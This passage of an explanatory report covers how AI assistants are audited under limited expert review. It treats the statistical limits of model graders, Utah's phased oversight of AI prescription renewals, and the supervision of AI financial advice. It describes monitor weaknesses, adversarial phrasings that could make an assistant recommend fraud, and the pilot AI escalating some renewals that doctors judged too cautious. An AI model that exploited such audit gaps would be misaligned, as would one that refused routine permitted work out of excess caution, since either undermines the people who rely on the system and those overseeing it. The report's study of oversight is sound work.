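Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much expert labelling any method of this kind could save. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of grades, the value of each expert label rises by a factor of at most:

*Maximum saving = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)*

They then showed that *ρ²* can't exceed one half if the grader agrees with the experts no more often than the assistant is right. In that case, the grades can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many answers the grader scores.

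A high rate of agreement with experts can mislead here too. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, a grader that approves every answer agrees with the experts more often than one with a 98% agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues also show that a grader can agree with the experts often, have no average bias, and still save them no work.

The limit applies only to unbiased estimates from simple random samples, when each answer is either right or wrong and the agreement rate is at least 50%. In the example of incomplete answers, the grader agrees with the pharmacists 92.5% of the time and the assistant is right 90% of the time, so the limit doesn't strictly apply. The saving is still only 1.6-fold.

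The researchers found much the same on real test sets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the saving exceeded twofold only when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the saving never exceeded twofold. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which model does the grading.

The most promising way around the limit is to make grading easier than answering, for instance by giving the grader an expert's rubric. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises from twofold to fourfold, although the actual saving may be much smaller. But experts can't write a rubric for every new question, and general rubrics may omit what matters in a particular case.

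Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no also helps. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, this raised the saving slightly above twofold for a model somewhat weaker than the grader, but not for a stronger one.

Stratified sampling might help too, because a grader that is worse than the assistant overall could be better on some subjects. The researchers checked this on MMLU's 57 subjects. The saving stayed below twofold in every subject when GPT-4 graded two stronger models, and exceeded twofold in at most six subjects when a stronger model graded GPT-4.

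Developers may also use a strong, expensive model to grade a smaller one that serves the public. The limit may not apply in that case, because the grader could be much more accurate than the assistant.

Halving the number of expert judgements is useful, but even if that saving applied fully to the strictest audit in the first table, the developer would still need nearly 15,000 judgements to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

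### What a sample cannot cover

An audit covers only the version of the assistant that gave the sampled answers, so a clean sample proves nothing about the assistant after the developer updates the model. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 after each monthly update would cost about $540,000 a year.

Reusing old measurements of a grader's accuracy is risky as well. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity, minus one, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Correcting both models' results with figures measured on only one of them can reverse the comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the corrected result confidently favoured the worse model. A developer could therefore conclude that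 an update had improved its assistant when the update had made it worse.

A change in the error rate causes a different problem. Suppose the share of incomplete answers doubles from 10% to 20% while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader will flag 18% of answers. With last month's expert labels, full-weight prediction-powered inference will estimate 16.5%, while the correction for sensitivity and specificity will give the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer that correction for this reason, despite its wider margins of error. Expert labels from the current month would fix the problem for either method.

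The grader can also change when its developer updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) treats this as a question of whether the system or its judge has changed. One check is to have the grader rescore a fixed set of old answers. If its verdicts have changed, so has the grader. If they haven't and it flags more of the new answers, the cause is more likely to be the assistant or its users.

A change in who uses the assistant can raise the error rate even if the model stays the same. In the painkiller example, if the risky share of conversations grew from 5% to 15%, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise from 0.295% to 0.685%. A developer with a stratified audit could recalculate the overall rate from the new shares without new labels, provided that the rate within each group hadn't changed. It would still need new labels for kinds of user who weren't in the original sample.

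Small audits are slow to detect a rise in the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose experts review 100 answers a day and the share rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. In a month, they would expect to find nine harmful answers instead of three. Over the same month, an assistant that gives a million answers a day would give about 60,000 more harmful answers than it would have at the old rate.

Deliberate manipulation is harder still to measure, because someone trying to make an assistant fail doesn't ask random questions. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets an assistant to recommend a fraudulent investment, a random sample of 2,995 will miss it 74% of the time. A fraudster who finds that phrasing can use it repeatedly or publish it for others to copy. The developer needs people to search for such weaknesses, and can't use an audit of ordinary conversations to predict how many they will find. The company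 being audited could also manipulate the result by choosing which conversations the auditors see, so an independent auditor should draw the sample.

Some harms never appear in the conversation, so reading more transcripts won't reveal them. A user who takes water tablets may ask about ibuprofen without mentioning them, receive an answer that looks reasonable and end up in hospital a week later. A saver may move a pension into cash and discover the loss only at retirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds no harmful events in a medical study to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that even when nearly everyone reports no burglaries, the conclusion depends on their telling the truth.

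A search of medical records can also miss harm that occurred. *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records* investigated diseases, measurements and prescriptions that seemed to be absent from groups of patients. In patients with heart failure, most of these apparent absences came from technical faults, mainly missing decimal points in disease codes. For medicines, the search often used very specific product codes while the records listed only the ingredient. A developer that searches hospital records for kidney injuries after ibuprofen advice and finds none should first check that the search can find patients known to have had one.

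## How have phased audits worked for AI that renews and writes prescriptions?

Utah is running a live test of whether sampled audits can replace full expert review. Doctronic, a health technology start-up, launched an AI system there in January 2026 that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the plan, doctors approve every renewal at first, later check renewals after they go out, and eventually review only a sample.

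However, Doctronic was still in the full-review phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers all of the state's prescribing pilots, doesn't report that any has moved to lighter review. The results so far therefore come from full review, not sampled audits. They also cover only medicine, although the scheme is open to companies in any regulated field.

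### How a renewal works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For Doctronic, it suspended the rule that only a licensed clinician can authorise a prescription renewal. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

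A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

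The approved list of about 190 drugs includes ramipril and amlodipine, so Evelyn, the customer in the pharmacy training scene, could renew both of her blood-pressure drugs this way. It also includes ibuprofen and a single pill that combines an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic, so the system may have to catch the "triple whammy" itself. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pain-management drugs, but the list attached to the agreement contains ibuprofen, naproxen and several other NSAIDs.

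### What each phase requires

The signed agreement sets out these phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

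Published accounts of the phases conflict. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug and the AI then handles that class on its own. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes a 10% sample directly after the first 250, and Fierce Healthcare also describes phase two as a 10% sample. Neither version matches the agreement, under which doctors retrospectively check all renewals for the next 1,000 patients.

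The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves the move.

This is a large improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread over 191 drugs would have averaged 1.3 per drug, and many drugs might not have appeared at all. The list divides the drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. Groups that patients seldom ask for will also stay under full review longer. But common drugs will still make up most of the prescriptions reviewed in each group, so doctors could easily miss a fault that affects one rarely requested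 drug.

A more basic weakness is that the agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI but doesn't set the rate the company must reach. According to the office's FAQ, an AI tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances. Without such a number in the contract, the state and the company have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

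Doctronic also has a financial reason to want lighter review. It charges patients $4 per renewal, which pays for 96 seconds of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. A six-minute check costs $15, while checking one renewal in ten costs an average of $1.50 per renewal. The company calls the fee temporary and expects it may fall.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

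| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor approved | about 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | about 22 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought this too cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of requests behind the percentages. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor approved. The true rate of agreement could then plausibly be between 86% and 94%.

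A disagreement didn't necessarily mean that the renewal was dangerous. TechTarget reports that the first doctors wanted more information in these cases, such as a laboratory result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update, reported that disagreements up to then carried no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, based on analyses that Doctronic itself supplied.

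The 91% agreement rate is fairer than the 97% rate because second doctors read only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also read the 655 approvals and questioned 5% of them, there would have been another 33 disputed renewals.

Even the 91% comes from Doctronic's own physicians, who have a commercial interest. They were also approving recommendations the AI had already made, which creates a risk of automation bias. And they relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they wouldn't know about Evelyn's over-the-counter painkillers if the AI hadn't asked about them.

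Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors from the same company can overlook the same thing.

The caution is also reassuring, since an unnecessary escalation takes some of a doctor's time while a missed one can injure a patient. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The office said it was in no hurry to see less caution. If Doctronic does tune the system, the AI will approve some of the requests it used to escalate, and the five-month results don't measure how well it handles those.

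### Why the earlier 99.2% is not comparable

Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's most likely diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the consultations. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors.

Those patients had come with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug is still safe and useful for someone who may have taken it for years. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often doctors would agree with a renewal. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah's Department of Commerce nevertheless said the data showed a match of more than 99% on prescription recommendations. Critics also pointed out that nobody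 had peer-reviewed the finding.

The 99.2% and 91% figures come from studies of different tasks, and a treatment plan can count as a match even when details differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the AI got worse. But anyone who had relied on the first figure would have expected doctors to dispute fewer than one renewal in 100, when they actually questioned nine in 100.

### The dispute with the licensing board

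On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps getting refills without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

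The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also states that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the AI performs the checks the board had listed. Officials invited the board to examine the agreement rates and help assess future proposals.

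This reply addresses the worry about patients in phase one but not the worry about later phases, because it relies on full review, which the pilot is designed to phase out. The American College of Physicians, a society of internal-medicine doctors, focused on that point in its own letter, opposing AI approval of renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly warned that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

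The best argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implies in its letter. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. An AI that asks about side effects every time could do better than a busy doctor who just approves the request. Oskowitz has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The pilot can't establish that the AI is safer, because none of its phases measures how often doctors make mistakes when renewing prescriptions without it. Having the same independent reviewers judge a comparison group of ordinary renewals would provide much better evidence.

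The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, also opposes AI renewals without a physician's input. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the association's chief executive, John Whyte, worried about a slippery slope from renewals to diagnostic tests. A few months later, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI diagnoses acne and recommends drugs for it.

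The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has stayed out of the dispute. It told Politico in January that the matter fell outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. A former FDA chief counsel thought the agency might leave the matter to the states or later require authorisation. For now, Utah's own review is the main safeguard before launch, so its quality matters more than it would if the FDA had tested the system.

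### What the state changed

An independent team also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it fail, and found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, according to the state's three-month update. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would prevent anyone from obtaining controlled substances. This offers some reassurance about patients who answer honestly, but less about people who lie to obtain another drug on the list.

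The same update reported no serious safety incidents. But the state relies on Doctronic and the public to report such incidents, and the agreement requires the company to report only harms it knows about. A patient who has a reaction to a renewed drug may go to their own doctor and never tell Doctronic.

The office has since started an independent review of the company's data, which addresses the most obvious weakness of the five-month results. It has tightened the requirements for health records and continuity of care, and clarified the terms on liability. It has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches. Removing a risky drug protects patients immediately, whereas an audit might need hundreds of prescriptions for that drug to detect a problem.

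In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A record could show that Evelyn's kidney function had declined since her last prescription, even if she didn't know it.

Liability is less settled. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. The contract leaves injured patients free to sue, and the state requires malpractice insurance or self-insurance. But under the contract, the state will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The office's FAQ, by contrast, describes licensing standards for the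 responsible professionals as "untouched". The protection in the contract may lead doctors to check less carefully.

The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals. Bill Hamilton, a physician on the board, told Fox 13 that this was not a blanket approval of AI pilots (*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). In October, the state also named a network of outside evaluators to judge whether new products meet its standards of evidence, though the state still makes the final decision.

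### Pilots with a stated pass mark

The later agreements are stricter. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. Doctors review the first 250 requests before release and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. They review the next 1,000 after release and must agree on more than 99% before monthly random sampling begins.

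August AI, which the state announced in October 2026, will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs for chronic conditions. Fox 13 reports that August AI's agreement sorts drugs by risk, improves the connection to health records and makes liability clearer. The agreement also provides for third-party evaluation, which Doctronic's pilot gained only after it started.

Nolla Health's pilot, announced at the same time, goes further than renewals. Its AI can diagnose mild to moderate acne and recommend treatments, but only creams and gels from an approved list. It has to block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

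In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. In the next stage, doctors review its decisions each week, after they have been made. In the final stage, they audit at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the system to full review.

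Doctronic's five-month results show how much the choice of pass mark matters. Its 91% agreement rate would fail both Legion's and Nolla's tests. If the state instead counted agreement by either of two doctors, the rate would be 97%, which would pass Nolla's test but fail Legion's. The tasks and drugs differ, so these results don't rank the three systems.

### What passing would show

Legion passes its first test if doctors disagree with it on no more than four of 250 requests. Even then, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests would also be a pass, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%. These tests can rule out a system that doctors often dispute, but not one that makes a serious error for one patient in 500, which would be 200 people if the AI renewed drugs for 100,000.

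A very high pass mark may also measure how often doctors defer to the AI rather than how good its recommendations are. If doctors judging Legion's requests agreed with one another only about 91% of the time, as Doctronic's reviewers seem to have done, even an excellent AI would struggle to reach 98% agreement with them unless they tended to defer to it. Doctors may agree more often on Legion's requests because its drugs and patients are more alike. The state could find out by asking a second doctor to judge a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first doctor's verdict.

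Nolla's two reviewers could provide that comparison, but the state needs to define agreement precisely, because the same AI could pass or fail depending on which approval rate the state uses. Suppose each doctor approves 95% of the prescriptions. If they object to the same ones, 95% have both doctors' approval. If they object to entirely different ones, only 90% do, although every prescription has at least one doctor's approval.

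Nolla's rule against missed hard stops is more directly about safety, but how much it shows depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If only ten of 300 patients were pregnant or otherwise ineligible, catching all ten would be compatible with missing up to 26% of such patients in the long run. Simulated patients would make this a much better test, because if the AI stopped all 60 of 60 ineligible simulated patients, the limit would fall to about 5%. The state already plans for independent auditors to stress-test the safeguards in these pilots, and those tests could include simulated patients.

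The largest change comes when doctors stop reading every case. In the first five months, for roughly 65 of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed the prescription but the first doctor questioned it. If that rate continued into phase three, all 65 prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. Doctors auditing 5–10% of cases would read between three and seven of them, leaving 58 to 62 unread. The second opinions suggest that most might be harmless, but those patients would lose the doctor's review they had in phase one.

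Doctronic's agreement includes other checks on these prescriptions. A model grader reviews every conversation, and an automated system looks for dangerous interactions. Every AI renewal also reaches the pharmacist labeled with its source, and the pharmacist can send it back to a doctor. The pharmacist may be the most useful check because they are independent of the company. But a pharmacist who fills Evelyn's ramipril won't know about the ibuprofen she buys at a supermarket unless someone asks her.

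## How is AI financial advice supervised and audited?

US brokerage firms already supervise human advisers by checking a selection of their work, much as Utah's doctors would check an AI's prescription renewals in the last phase of the state's pilots. Replacing full review with audits should therefore be easier in finance than in medicine, where Utah had to suspend a rule before an AI could renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. But the financial supervision rules apply to regulated firms, and many savers ask a general-purpose chatbot instead.

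### When an answer becomes advice

A firm's duties depend on the kind of answer it gives a client. *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), a guide for automated advice firms from the Australian regulator ASIC, distinguishes factual information, advice and personal advice. Anyone can give factual information without a licence. An answer becomes advice if it contains a recommendation or opinion that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence a decision about a financial product. It becomes personal advice if the provider has considered the client's objectives, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so.

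In ASIC's examples, a website that lists the features of financial products provides information. An app that recommends four model portfolios without asking about the user gives general advice, and one that asks about the user's finances and goals before recommending a portfolio gives personal advice.

The UK distinguishes several levels of financial help. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by a Gibraltar law firm, describes education, which explains how things work, and guidance, which sets out options without telling the client what to do. Since April 2026, firms have also been able to offer targeted support, suggesting a ready-made option to a group of people in similar circumstances. Full advice is a personal recommendation. It offers the most protection and costs the most.

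A chatbot can cover all of these in a few minutes. It might explain what a pension fund is, list the saver's options and then, when pressed, say what it would do in the saver's position.

### What suitability means for one client

A firm that makes a personal recommendation has a duty of suitability, meaning the recommendation must fit the client's objectives, finances and needs. Australian law imposes a duty to act in the client's best interests, and the regulator, ASIC, applies it equally to human and automated advice.

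Daniel, an invented client, has a £100,000 pension invested entirely in shares and asks whether to move it into cash. The table varies a few facts about him and leaves out tax.

| Daniel's circumstances | What they do to the answer |
|---|---|
| Aged 62, retires next year and will use £60,000 of the pension to clear his mortgage | A 30% fall in shares would leave him £10,000 after paying the mortgage, instead of £40,000. Moving at least the £60,000 into cash makes sense. |
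| Aged 62, no mortgage, will draw on the pension for 25 years | He needs some cash for the first few years, but moving everything would expose the rest to inflation. |
| Aged 35, no debts, retires in 30 years | If cash earns 1% a year less than inflation, his £100,000 will buy what £74,000 buys today. If shares earn 4% more than inflation, it will buy what £324,000 buys today. |
| Aged 35, owes £10,000 on a credit card at 25% interest | The debt costs him about £2,500 a year, and moving the pension into cash does nothing to reduce it. He has asked the wrong question. |

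An expert who checks this advice has to establish whether the adviser asked for these facts and whether the recommendation follows from them.

### How brokers supervise human advisers

FINRA is the self-regulatory body for US brokers. Its rule *3110. Supervision*, as amended to November 2020, requires a registered principal (a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA registration) to review all of a firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. However, a note to the rule lets the firm use a risk-based system instead of examining every transaction in detail, provided the system focuses on the areas with the most numerous and serious violations.

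The rule treats advisers' letters and emails similarly. The firm must review those that involve complaints, instructions, clients' money or subjects specified in other rules. It decides how much of the rest to read based on the risk. A firm that doesn't read every message before it is sent must train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them.

Some of the rule's details would improve the supervision of medical AI too. The record has to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Supervisors generally can't review their own work, report to the people they supervise or let those people set their pay. Because supervisors still work for the firm, the rule also requires procedures to manage conflicts of interest, such as those created by the revenue an adviser brings in.

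FINRA's rule doesn't specify how many messages a firm must read or how many faults it may find. A firm also learns almost nothing about the messages that a risk-based selection leaves out. If a filter picks out 1,000 of a month's 20,000 messages, principals could also read 300 of the other 19,000 at random. If they found no faults, the firm could rule out a fault rate above about 1% in those 19,000, or 190 messages. A firm that already pays for risk-based review could add this sample at modest cost.

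### What FINRA expects when firms use AI

Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, FINRA adds that a firm using generative AI to review its emails should have policies for governing the technology, including for managing the model's risks. A firm that replaces a human reviewer with a model therefore has to supervise the model as well.

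FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) gives the most detailed suggestions. It suggests that firms consider testing a system's accuracy and reliability before using it, storing its prompts and answers, recording which model version produced each answer, and having people regularly check the answers for errors and bias. It doesn't give a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

According to the report, firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, and have concentrated on making internal work more efficient. FINRA's experience with these tools is therefore of limited help in judging advice to clients.

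A firm that let a chatbot talk to clients would have to work out how the law classifies its answers. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms’ use of GenAI*, notes that they may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, each with its own requirements for review and record-keeping. Whether the product is practical could depend on the classification. Brokers can review much of their correspondence selectively, but a principal generally has to approve retail communications before use, and no firm could do that for every reply in a live conversation.

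FINRA has asked firms for feedback on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that good logs and clear limits on what an agent may do were becoming baseline expectations, although FINRA had not yet changed its rules.

### How firms check a rule-based robo-adviser

Older robo-advisers use written rules to turn a client's answers to a fixed set of questions into a portfolio, which makes them much easier to check than chatbots. If a robo-adviser sorts clients into six age bands, five time horizons, four levels of debt and three attitudes to risk, there are 360 possible client profiles. A human adviser can decide what advice each profile should get, and a program can run all 360 through the system and list any that get a different answer.

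ASIC expects firms to document the algorithm's purpose and design, including its decision rules where relevant. Firms should have a written test plan with test cases and results, and test thoroughly before the first client uses the system and regularly afterwards. They should also control who can change the algorithm and be able to show every change made over the past seven years. After each change, the firm can rerun the 360 profiles and review the answers that changed.

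Firms can also use exception reports, which automatically list cases outside set limits. For Daniel's robo-adviser, a report might list every client over 60 whom the system advised to hold more than 80% in shares. A qualified adviser then reads those cases first.

In addition to testing of the algorithm, ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice that clients received and check that it complied with the law. According to Mondaq, ASIC said that these reviews should be frequent, should not be a box-ticking exercise, and should consider relevant material from outside the automated advice. A reviewer could then discover, for example, a debt that the questionnaire didn't cover. At half an hour per case and the $60 to $180 an hour that Mercor advertises for finance experts, reviewing 300 cases would cost $9,000 to $27,000.

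Under the guide, a firm that has made a serious error should stop giving advice until it has corrected the fault, and then review the advice it has already given, according to Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?* ASIC warns that only suspending the algorithm is unlikely to be enough.

### Why free-text advice is harder to check

ASIC wants at least one person in the firm to understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, even if an outside company built it. A large language model has no list of rules for that person to read. The firm can write instructions for the model, but can't be sure it will follow them in every conversation.

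The firm also cannot test every possible client. Daniel might say that he is 62, that he retires next spring, or that he is "nearly done with work". He might mention the mortgage in his first message, in his tenth, or not at all. The model may also give different answers to the same question, and its developer may update it, so last month's test results may no longer apply.

A firm can test an AI assistant with sets of similar invented clients. An adviser could write 50 clients and make four versions of each, changing one important fact at a time, such as the retirement date. Wording each version in five different ways would produce 1,000 conversations. A program can check whether the assistant asked about age, debts and time horizon, so the adviser can concentrate on whether the recommendation changed when the important fact did and stayed the same when only the wording changed. This would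 catch an assistant that gives the same confident answer to a 62-year-old and an otherwise identical 35-year-old. The firm would still need a random sample of real conversations to measure the error rate.

Good records would make that sample easier to review. REGLLM, the small experimental system for financial regulation, logs every step the agent takes and every intervention by its supervisor program. Sarkar designed the log to record which principle triggered each intervention, so a reviewer could see why the system escalated a case. The log is less useful for finding cases that the system should have escalated but didn't.

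### Testing and oversight in the UK

Targeted support could make expert review cheaper, because the firm suggests an option to a whole group. For example, an adviser can examine whether a cash fund suits people who are within two years of retirement and plan to withdraw their whole pension, and that judgement then covers everyone in the group. But the assistant could still put someone in the wrong group. If it never asks a customer when they will retire, it may suggest an option that suits the group but not them.

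The FCA runs two schemes for firms that want to test AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still experimenting, while AI Live Testing, run with its technical partner Advai, is for firms ready to use AI with real customers. The second group in AI Live Testing could begin testing in April 2026. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials of AI agents for retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). These agents might move idle cash into a better account or adjust a portfolio when markets swing. Joining a scheme shows that a firm is willing to be supervised, but its assistant still has to be judged on the results.

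IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, distinguishes four levels of human oversight of AI, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*. At the strictest level, a person decides freely whether to use anything the AI suggests. At the second, the AI acts only if a person approves, which is pre-release review. At the third, it acts unless a person objects, and at the fourth it acts alone. If a busy adviser doesn't open the AI's message about a transaction in time, the transaction goes through at the third level but not at the second.

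The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, recommends in its final guidance that banks and other financial firms define when an AI agent must escalate to a human for approval, based on the risk of each use, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). It also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This change is sensible, because a supervisor has less basis for guessing where an AI will make mistakes than where a familiar human adviser will.

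### Whether the rules reach a general-purpose chatbot

Financial advice rules mostly don't cover general-purpose AI assistants that people use on their own. FINRA's rule binds its member firms, so it covers a chatbot that a broker offers to clients but not one that someone uses without a broker. ASIC's definition of advice could in principle cover any business that recommends financial products, including by computer. But ASIC wrote its 2016 guide for firms that set out to give financial advice, and it is much less clear whether the guide covers developers of general-purpose assistants.

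The UK's FCA holds that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), an opinion article by a solicitor, disputes this but accepts that there are real legal complications. Hassans points to some of them: the developer hasn't set out to give financial advice, the user hasn't engaged anyone, and it is unclear whether anybody is acting "by way of business".

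Unlike regulated firms, chatbot developers mostly don't have to answer for the financial advice their products give. A UK saver who loses money after following a chatbot's advice can't go to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the national compensation scheme, according to TechRadar's *The AI advice gap*. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) cites an FCA finding that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports that only 40% of those who use AI for advice realise that they have no recourse if something goes wrong.

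The FCA has considered changing the boundary of what it regulates. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) examines how AI could change the industry by 2030. It recommended that the FCA study the effects of general-purpose models within three to six months and then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The review did not propose regulating these models now. In October 2026, Jessica Rusu of the FCA said that its answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer". EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was adding six of the review's recommendations to existing work and planned to test how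 firms use AI.

A clearer boundary would help savers understand the risk, but it wouldn't ensure that an expert checks the answers. Hassans argues that regulating every general-purpose model would be unworkable and would probably lead chatbots to refuse questions about money, which would hurt people who could never afford an adviser. The firm asks instead whether regulators could let an AI advise on a few products, or advise a few types of customer, and widen the permission as evidence builds up. Utah has taken much the same approach to prescriptions.

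The FCA has warned technology companies that they can't escape regulation by calling themselves technology providers. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the warning named no company and coincided with the UK launch of Meta's AI agent, Muse. The US version can use a customer's bank balances, investments and mortgage details to give personalised guidance. The UK version can renew car insurance and chase refunds, but Meta has left out bank account access and personalised guidance until it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs. The threat of regulation can therefore change a product even when the regulator hasn't penalised anyone.

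### How good the answers are

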